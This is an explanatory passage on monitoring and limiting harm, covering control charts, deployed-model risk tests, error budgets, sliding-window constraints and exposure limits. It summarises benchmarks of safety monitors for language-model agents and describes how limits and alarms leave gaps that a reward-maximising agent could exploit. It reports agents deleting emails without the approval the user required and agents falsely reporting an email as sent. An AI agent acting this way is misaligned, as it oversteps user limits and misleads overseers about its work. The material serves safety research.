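A *Shewhart chart* looks at each reading separately and usually raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the mean. A *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum") keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

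$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is the excess that the chart tolerates at each step, and is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. An *EWMA chart* (for "exponentially weighted moving average") tracks a recent average,

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the newest reading. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a reading from ten steps ago has a weight of only 0.02. The chart discounts the past, whereas a discounted constraint discounts the future.

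The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for charts that detect shifts in both directions. The first row gives the average time to a false alarm.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limit 3 | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
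| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has a 2.3% chance of crossing the Shewhart limit, so an alarm takes about 44 readings (1/0.023) on average. The CUSUM rises by an average of 0.5 per reading after the same shift, so it needs about ten readings to reach its alarm limit of 5. It is four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. JMP's software guide *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* cites the same factor of four from a 1976 paper. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is faster, and operators often run both.

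These figures assume that the readings follow a normal distribution and that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator underestimates the baseline variation, false alarms become more frequent. In one example with 100 baseline readings, the chapter widens the EWMA limit by about 15% to allow for this. A normal distribution fits a machine part's diameter better than a robot's costs, which may be zero at almost every step. If the robot was already causing harm during the baseline period, that level of harm becomes part of the baseline, a weakness the chart shares with trend constraints.

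### The rules on the six policies

We can apply the same rules to the raw costs of the six example policies. Suppose the single-step rule raises an alarm when a step's cost exceeds 4, the CUSUM has $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$, and the EWMA has $\lambda = 0.2$, starts at zero and raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.8.

| Policy | Single step | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | never | step 7 | step 8 |
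| Spike | step 5 | step 5 | step 5 |
| Early | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| Late | step 10 | step 9 | step 9 |
| Credit | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| Lottery (bad episodes) | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |

If someone stops the robot at the alarm, Lottery's bad episodes cause 10 units of harm instead of 100. Stopping Late one step earlier cuts its harm from 10 to 5. The alarm does not protect the person hit in Spike or Credit, because the monitor reacts only after the robot has caused the harm.

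The CUSUM detects Steady only because the allowance of 0.5 is below Steady's cost of 1. With $k = 1$, the sum would stay at zero forever. More generally, writing out the formula shows that the chart stays silent exactly when every stretch of $n$ consecutive steps satisfies

$$\sum_{\text{stretch}} x_t \le h + kn.$$

With the settings above, this allows 8 units of harm in ten steps and 503 in a thousand. The limit $h$ therefore restricts bursts, while $k$ sets the average harm per step that the operator will accept indefinitely.

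### Why the sum stops at zero

The floor prevents good periods from cancelling later harm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compare two ways of monitoring deaths after surgery. The older one, VLAD, plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths. It has no floor, so a surgeon can "build up credit" during a good period, which a later deterioration has to use up before the chart shows a problem. Its control limits also widen over time, which makes late changes harder to detect.

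Their preferred method is a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's risk. If the expected probability of death is $p$ and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, the scores are

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p}\ \text{ for a death} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{1+p}\ \text{ for a survival}.$$

At $p = 10\%$ these are about 0.60 and −0.10, so one death outweighs six survivals.

In one simulation, the death rate was the expected 10%, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. Six deaths add 3.59 to the CUSUM, which cannot fall below zero, so it was above its limit of 3.4 at patient 100 in all 10,000 runs, compared with 32% of runs for VLAD. Without the floor at zero, the sum would have averaged about −2.4 after 93 patients, and the six deaths would have raised it to only about 1.2.

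Slow or rare changes remain hard to detect. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of the CUSUM charts were above their limit at patient 200. VLAD did slightly better in the first 50 patients but reached only 21% by patient 200. Lowering the limit would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of limit as a balance between the average time to detect a real change and the average time to a false alarm.

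Operators usually reset a CUSUM to zero after investigating an alarm. If they aren't sure the repair worked, they can restart it at $h/2$ instead. In the textbook's example, the CUSUM then detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, and the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### Tests that limit the chance of any false alarm

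A control chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead limit the probability of *ever* raising one. They monitor the *running risk*, which is the average expected loss since deployment:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the model's expected loss at step $i$, for example its probability of a wrong answer. The model's risk before deployment is $R_0$, and the operator tolerates an increase of up to $\epsilon$. Both risks are unknown, so the test calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on $R_0$ and a lower bound $L_t$ on $\bar R_t$. It raises an alarm when

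$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon.$$

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 90% bound has a 10% chance of being wrong each time, so an operator who recalculates it after every reading has many chances to raise a false alarm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation with up to 1,000 readings, the false-alarm rate of such a bound quickly rose above 10%. Their time-uniform bound kept the rate below 10% under continuous monitoring.

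The test ignores changes that don't make the model worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested for a 10% increase in errors. Moving the digits was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the least noticeable to a person.

But the running risk lets past good steps offset later errors without limit, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate before deployment and the operator tolerates 10%. If the rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 steps, the running risk takes another 500 steps to reach 10%. If the jump comes after 10,000 steps, it takes another 5,000. The delay comes from the definition of the running risk, so an operator who knew every error probability exactly would still face it.

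Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. The newest tests exclude the earlier good results. Adding these tests weakens the guarantee, which now covers only the average time to a false alarm. That average is at least $1/\delta$ steps if each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$.

The test also requires labels showing which outputs were wrong, and these can be expensive to obtain. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends this kind of alarm to systems without such labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that label-free methods need assumptions that are hard to verify. They combine a few human labels with many from another model, and use the human labels to correct that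 model's bias.

This alarm was tested on a small language model that answered questions, with one human-checked and 15 machine-checked answers per step. From step 200, the test included questions that the model couldn't answer. The running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a test that used only the human-checked answers. The first 80 steps of delay occurred because the running risk was averaged with the good period before step 200, and the other 220 were needed to collect enough evidence. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a lower chance would wait longer.

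### Error budgets with several windows

Engineers who run large online services face the same problem with failed requests. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its *error budget*, enough for about 43 minutes of complete outage. An alarm that goes off whenever the error rate over ten minutes exceeds 0.1% could do so 144 times a day while the service still meets its target.

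Requiring an error to persist before an alarm fires allows repeated short failures to go undetected. If an alarm requires ten continuous minutes of failure, a complete five-minute outage every ten minutes never triggers it, although each outage uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget. The benchmark score based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps has the same weakness.

Google instead measures the *burn rate*, which is the error rate divided by the rate that would exactly use up the budget in 30 days. A single threshold still leaves gaps. An alarm for a burn rate of 36 over one hour never goes off at a burn rate of 35, which uses the whole budget in less than a day. Google therefore recommends several alarms:

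| Burn rate above | Long window | Short window | Budget used over the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | page an engineer |
| 3 | 1 day | 2 hours | 10% | open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | open a ticket |

An alarm goes off only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both windows. The long window makes sure the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one ends the alarm soon after the problem stops. In a complete outage, the first alarm goes off after about 52 seconds, because by then 1.44% of the hour's requests have failed. Errors at twice the sustainable rate trigger the last alarm after a day and a half.

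This approach needs a lot of traffic. With only ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and immediately pages an engineer. Google suggests adding artificial requests or pooling several small services, but both can hide failures. If a fault affects only real users, the successful artificial requests lower the error rate, and in a pool the complete failure of one service may not count as significant. Google acknowledges that the alarm comes too late for rare, high-value requests, and it also comes too late for a robot whose first serious error injures someone.

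### Permitted actions and repaired damage

Language-model agents, which use tools such as email and file systems to carry out long tasks, also raise the question of what the monitor should record. Suppose the delivery robot may leave a parcel against a corridor wall as long as people can get past. Each parcel meets the rule, but ten together may block a fire exit. A check on single actions would miss the blocked exit. A check on the final state would catch it but miss an agent that deletes a file without permission and then restores it.

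Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, therefore check both. They classify a run as unsafe if any action broke the rule or if the final state is unacceptable, and a run that has crossed the line stays unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage. If $v_t$ is 1 when a violation occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the record is

$$U_t = \max(U_{t-1},\ v_t).$$

This record can only stay the same or rise, whereas a CUSUM falls again during good periods. Good periods therefore can't cancel out earlier violations, but the record doesn't distinguish one violation from a hundred.

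One benchmark tests whether agents still follow a rule that the user stated much earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue tidying and doesn't repeat the rule. The agent then deletes emails without asking, even though nobody is attacking or misleading it.

The benchmark has 103 such scenarios, each in four versions. The history is either short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and the user either repeats the rule or doesn't. A "GHOST" event occurs when the agent completes the task safely if the history is long and the user repeats the rule, but unsafely if the user doesn't.

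With a long history, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the rule and in 12.4% when the user didn't. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% either way. GHOST events occurred in 11.5% of matched pairs for GPT-5.5, and in 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models. These rates combine forbidden actions with unacceptable final states, so they don't measure how often checking for only one of these would have missed the harm.

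Shen and colleagues also show how a small risk per step adds up over a run. If an agent that has been safe so far has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of a violation at each safety-critical opportunity, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and 100 opportunities, the probability of at least one violation is 63%. The result holds only if the risk persists. If the risk started at 1% and halved each time, the probability of a violation would stay below 2% however long the agent ran.

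A monitor can interrupt this accumulation if it checks actions before they take effect. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores the user's rules, restores the relevant ones when a task resumes and checks each proposed action against them. With it, they observed no GHOST events for GPT-5.5, and the rate for Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model on this measure, fell from 27.8% to 1.9%. Because the test had only 103 scenarios, observing no events is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% in new scenarios.

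### Judging a run and finding the unsafe step

That system checks actions against rules the user has stated. Many errors break no stated rule, and a monitor has to recognise them from the record of the run. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. It contains 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each, with 978 risky steps in total. The failures are the agents' own mistakes, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient or reporting an email as sent when the tool had returned an error.

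The main tests use 536 synthetic runs, 400 of them risky. Performance is measured by F1, a score up to 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best score for judging whole runs, compares with trained people as follows:

| Task | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 91 | 80 |
| Find the risky steps | 90 | 59 |
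| Also name the kind of failure (five kinds) | 82 | 46 |
| Also name the exact subtype (twelve) | 73 | 36 |

No model exceeded 38 on the last task. People found the risky steps almost as reliably as they judged whole runs. The model did much worse, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. A model can therefore detect that a run went wrong without being able to show an operator where.

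A live monitor also has to decide before it has seen the rest of the run. Wang and colleagues cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and mixed these with 400 harmless partial runs. The published scores imply these counts:

| Monitor | Risky full runs detected (of 400) | False alarms (of 136) | Risky partial runs detected (of 400) | False alarms (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 350 | 33 | 161 | 26 |
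| GPT-5.5 | 342 | 55 | 180 | 52 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 383 | 126 | 383 | 375 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 42 | 12 | 26 | 22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 88% of risky runs when given the whole record but only 40% at the first risky step. It also raised fewer false alarms on partial runs, so some of the drop comes from applying a higher threshold for raising an alarm, and lowering that threshold might recover part of it. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentDoG and LlamaGuard, two models built to judge safety, using each model's original instructions. LlamaGuard flagged almost nothing. AgentDoG flagged almost everything, and its accuracy on full runs was 73%, slightly below the 75% that a monitor would achieve by raising an alarm every time.

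Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The benchmark may also be easier than real monitoring, because Wang and colleagues kept only synthetic runs that all three annotators accepted, which removed the ambiguous cases. Because the runs had already finished, the tests measure whether a monitor recognises the first risky step, not whether an alarm then would have prevented the harm.

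## Sliding windows and combined constraints

Google's alarms use several windows because a single threshold misses failures that stay just below it. Constraints on a learning agent have a similar problem, because each leaves the agent free to vary some feature of harm. A limit on the undiscounted total lets the agent choose when to do harm. A discounted limit gives later harm little weight, so the agent can delay it. A trend rule doesn't limit the level of harm, so harm can start high. A rule that subtracts good from harm lets the agent offset harm with good, and a per-step cap lets it repeat any harm that stays below the cap.

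A ban on all harm is an exception, because if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the per-step cap, the total, the discounted total and the CVaR limit all allow exactly the same policies and leave no permitted harm to rearrange. But a ban may leave the agent unable to do its job, as when a delivery robot has to stay at its dock because it can't rule out every collision.

### Limits on every run of steps

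A *sliding-window constraint* limits the total cost of every run of $w$ consecutive steps:

$$\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} c_i \le B \quad \text{for every } t = w, \dots, T.$$

With $w = 1$, each window is a single step, so this is a pointwise constraint. With $w = T$, the only window is the whole episode, so $B$ is a cumulative budget. For values of $w$ in between, the rule limits both bursts of harm and its long-run rate. If harm is never negative, no step can cause more than $B$, and the average per step over a long run can't exceed about $B/w$. With a limit of 4 units on every three steps, an agent can cause at most 1,336 units of harm in 1,000 steps, by causing 4 units at the first step and at every third step after that.

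A sliding window catches bursts of harm that fixed blocks can miss. If a run is divided into five-step blocks, each limited to 5 units of harm, an agent can cause 5 units at step 5 and 5 more at step 6 without breaking the limit, because each new block renews the allowance, just as each new episode does. A five-step sliding window with the same limit rules this out because some windows contain both steps. If the window continues across episodes, it also stops the delivery robot from renewing its allowance by ending its round early.

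The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) dealt with the same problem in a case about a limit on working hours, which was an average of 48 hours a week over each six-month period. Suppose someone works 36 hours a week for three months, 60 hours a week for the next six, and 36 hours a week for the last three. Both fixed periods average 48 hours, but the six months in the middle average 60. The court ruled that a country using fixed periods must also ensure that the 48-hour average is respected over every six-month period that straddles two of them.

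A sliding window doesn't prevent cancellation if costs can be negative. Suppose the robot clears a box from a fire exit, has a collision, and then clears another box, with costs of −8, 10 and −8. If the steps before and after these cost 0, no three-step window totals more than 2. The designer still has to keep useful acts out of the cost.

### Learning within a window

A window constraint can also make learning harder. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on a weighted sum of the action's features. The agent has to learn the weights by trying actions. Every run of $w$ actions must satisfy the constraint from the start, so the agent can't violate it while exploring.

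Even an agent that knows all the rewards can gain a little by front-loading. Suppose each action is a number between 0 and 1 that is both its reward and its cost, and any four consecutive actions may total at most 2. Choosing 0.5 every time is optimal if the number of steps is a multiple of four. Over six steps it earns 3, but the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 earns 4, because the run ends before the agent has to compensate for its last two actions. For constraints of this kind, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the gain over the best repeated action has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the run.

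The agent may also be unable to move from one safe behaviour to another. Suppose the delivery robot may drive on the left or the right of a corridor, but a rule requires any two consecutive steps to be on the same side. The robot can stay safely on either side forever, but it can never switch, even if it discovers after one step that the other side is faster. Hosseini and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the reward lost can grow in proportion to the length of the run, whatever learning method the agent uses.

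They measure this difficulty with the *transition diameter* $\tau$, the largest number of steps the agent may need to switch from repeating one permitted action to repeating another without breaking any window on the way. For a window with a cost budget, $\tau$ is only $w-1$. An action that the agent may repeat forever costs at most $B/w$, so after $j$ steps of the new action the window's total is at most

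$$(w-j)\frac{B}{w} + j\,\frac{B}{w} = B.$$

The agent can therefore switch immediately, and the old action has left its recent history after $w-1$ steps. Switching takes longer if the constraint limits how much the action can change. In one experiment with such a limit, each switch took 20 steps for a window of eight and 92 for a window of 32.

Their algorithm therefore switches only after it has gathered much more information. Its expected loss compared with the best permitted sequence grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T} + \tau d + w$, where $d$ is the number of features. In a run of 16,384 steps with a window of eight, a version that switched readily made about 135 switches, which took up 2,700 steps. A version that switched much less readily made about 20 switches, which took up 400 steps, but it adapted more slowly. An intermediate setting lost the least reward.

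Some constraints also require planning ahead. In another experiment, costs counted more at the start of a window than at the end. Repeating the best permitted action earned a reward of 0.6 per step, while the best alternating sequence earned 0.7. An agent that always chose the most rewarding action currently allowed earned about 0.55, because it used up allowance that would have been worth more later.

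### Recommending videos and routing questions

Hosseini and colleagues also tested their approach on two practical problems. In the first, a system recommended short videos from eight categories, and no category could appear more than five times in any 20 recommendations. In the second, a system sent each question to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the total cost of any five consecutive answers had to stay within a budget. The results after 5,000 steps were:

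| Task | Method | Average reward | Windows over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | no constraint | 0.498 | 4,241 |
| | adjustable penalty | 0.488 | 4,163 |
| | exact, updates at every step | 0.488 | 0 |
| | exact, rare updates | 0.484 | 0 |
| Routing, budget 0.15 | no constraint | 0.777 | 1,089 |
| | adjustable penalty | 0.779 | 1,116 |
| | exact, updates at every step | 0.771 | 0 |
| | exact, rare updates | 0.769 | 0 |
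| Routing, budget 0.40 | no constraint | 0.777 | 68 |
| | adjustable penalty | 0.777 | 68 |
| | exact, updates at every step | 0.779 | 0 |
| | exact, rare updates | 0.780 | 0 |

In the video task, the adjustable penalty broke the limit in 84% of windows and earned no more reward than the exact method that updated at every step. Compared with no constraint, exact compliance reduced the reward by 2% to 3% in the video task and by about 1% in the routing task with the tighter budget. The looser routing budget hardly affected the choice of model, and the differences in reward are too small to be meaningful.

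The router had two advantages that a robot may lack. Each model's price was available before the router chose one, whereas a robot often has to predict whether a shortcut will end in a collision. The router could also decline to answer, at no cost, when every model was too expensive. If a robot's predictions of harm are wrong, or if stopping can cause harm, it can't guarantee that every window stays within the limit.

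### Every constraint on the six policies

The table compares the main constraints on the ten-step example, including a three-step window with a limit of 4. "Always" means in every episode that can occur.

| Constraint | Limit | Steady | Spike | Early | Late | Credit | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step, always | 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Mean cost of each step | 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
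| Mean total | 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Total, in at least 90% of episodes | 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Total, always | 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Total, always | 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Running total, always | 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
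| Mean discounted total, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 5 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Long-run average, if harmless steps follow | 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No rise from step to step | none | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No positive slope over ten steps | none | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Barrier rule on cost, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
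| Fixed blocks of five steps, always | 5 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Every three-step window, always | 4 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The strict per-step cap, the barrier rule, the five-step blocks and the three-step window each reject every policy except Steady. All four limit harm over a short period in every episode. The highest three-step totals are 3 for Steady, 9 for Early and Late, 10 for Spike and Credit, and 30 for Lottery.

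Some weaker rules achieve the same result when combined. A cap on the mean cost of each step leaves only Steady and Lottery, and a CVaR limit then rejects Lottery. The CVaR limit also works in combination with the discounted limit, which rejects Early and Credit, and the no-rise rule, which rejects Spike and Late.

These combinations work on the six examples but can still accept unsafe policies. Suppose one episode in a hundred has a collision at each of its ten steps and the others are harmless. The CVaR at 10% is then exactly 10, the mean cost of each step is 0.1, the mean discounted total is about 0.45, and the cost never rises within an episode. This policy passes both combinations, but the three-step window rejects it.

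### Adding a long-run total

Like the per-step cap, the three-step window allows Steady to continue indefinitely. Preventing this requires adding a long-run limit, such as at most 100 units in any 1,000 steps. Steady then has to stop after its first 100 scrapes and wait for the oldest ones to leave the 1,000-step window.

If the designer also keeps the cap of 2 per step, the three limits are:

$$c_t \le 2, \qquad \text{any 3 steps} \le 4, \qquad \text{any 1,000 steps} \le 100.$$

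Each limit prevents something that the other two allow. Without the cap, the robot could cause 4 units of harm in a single step. Without the three-step window, it could cause 2 units at each of 50 consecutive steps. Without the long-run total, it could cause more than 1,300 units in 1,000 steps.

The robot can still cause most of its harm early by repeating a cycle of 2, 2 and 0 units of harm per step, which uses up the long-run total in 74 steps. A fourth limit of 20 units in any 100 steps would spread the same harm over at least 414 steps. The extra limit is worthwhile only for hazards where pauses reduce the damage, such as an overheating motor.

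### Exposure limits at work

Rules for hazardous chemicals in the workplace have long combined limits over different periods. NIOSH, the US institute that recommends occupational safety limits, uses three main types. A *time-weighted average* covers a working day of up to ten hours, a *short-term exposure limit* usually covers any 15 minutes, and a *ceiling* applies at every moment. US regulations average exposure over an eight-hour shift:

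$$E = \frac{C_1T_1 + C_2T_2 + \dots + C_nT_n}{8},$$

where $C_i$ is the concentration during a period of $T_i$ hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016) give the example of a worker exposed to 150 parts per million (ppm) for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four hours. The average is 81.25 ppm, which is acceptable under a limit of 100 ppm even though the worker spent two hours above that level.

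An average alone would also allow exposure at eight times the limit for one hour if the worker had none for the rest of the shift. ACGIH, a US professional body for industrial hygiene, warns against this pattern in its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*. Its short-term limits apply even when the daily average is acceptable, because brief high exposure can cause irritation, lasting tissue damage or drowsiness that leads to accidents. Exposures between the average limit and the short-term limit should each last less than 15 minutes, occur at most four times a day and be at least an hour apart.

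*Permissible Exposure Limits*, a set of tables from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists California's limits for the solvent toluene as of November 2021: an eight-hour average of 10 ppm, a short-term limit of 150 ppm averaged over 15 minutes, and a ceiling of 500 ppm. The eight-hour average allows a daily exposure of 10 × 8 = 80 ppm-hours. By itself, it would permit 4,800 ppm for one minute. With the ceiling added, the worst peak is 500 ppm for 9.6 minutes. The short-term limit cuts this to 4.5 minutes in any 15. Two full 15-minute exposures at 150 ppm use 75 of the 80 ppm-hours, so the daily average limits how often such peaks can recur.

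The right combination of limits depends on how a substance causes harm. ACGIH recommends a ceiling for substances that act quickly. When a substance has mainly long-term effects but also some immediate ones, it usually adds a short-term limit to the limit on average exposure.

The workplace rules also have gaps. If instant measurement isn't feasible, US regulations assess the ceiling as a 15-minute average, so a ceiling of 500 ppm could permit 1,500 ppm for five minutes if the air was clean for the other ten. ACGIH also notes that people with short working weeks may take a second job with similar exposure and be overexposed even though neither job exceeds its limits. An agent could likewise exceed a sensible total if several systems each gave it a separate budget.

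Employers and regulators have long used layered limits, which shows that such limits are workable but not how much harm each layer prevents. Workplace exposure mostly follows from how the work is done, whereas a reward-maximising agent may search for the highest-reward way to use every allowance.

### The price of more limits

Each added constraint can only remove policies from the feasible set, so the best achievable reward stays the same or falls. If the limits conflict, no policy may satisfy them all, and with several exact budgets, even checking whether one does can be computationally hard. *MDPO* (2026), which trains robot hands with both cumulative and per-step limits, notes that loosening the cumulative limits may improve performance but can make per-step violations more likely.

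Combining constraints can also weaken the theory behind a training method. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses strict per-step limits alongside cumulative ones. Its convergence proof assumes that a policy within the cumulative limits also meets the per-step limits on average. Spike is a counterexample because it meets a cumulative limit of 10 but always has a cost of 10 at step 5. The paper suggests restricting the allowed policies so that the assumption holds.

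A sliding window also requires more memory than a budget for the whole episode. The agent must track the last $w-1$ costs, rather than just the remaining budget, because it has to know when each cost will leave the window. Hosseini and colleagues note that the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the window length. With eight video categories and a window of 20, there are $8^{19}$ sequences of recent recommendations, or about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. Their system planned only five steps ahead in that task.

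A designer can save memory by making the rule slightly stricter. To limit harm in any 1,000 steps, the robot could store subtotals for blocks of 100 steps. Any 1,000-step window overlaps at most eleven blocks, so if no eleven consecutive blocks together exceed the budget, no window does. The robot then stores eleven numbers instead of 999, but may have to stop a little earlier than the original rule requires.

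Finally, whoever sets a constraint has to justify its window length and limit. For toluene, OSHA's tables list a federal eight-hour average limit of 200 ppm, a NIOSH recommendation of 100 ppm and a California limit of 10 ppm. OSHA tightened its limits for 212 substances in 1989 and set new ones for another 164, but a federal appeals court struck down both sets in 1992. ACGIH cautions that its own values are not "fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions", and that some people may become ill at exposures below them.
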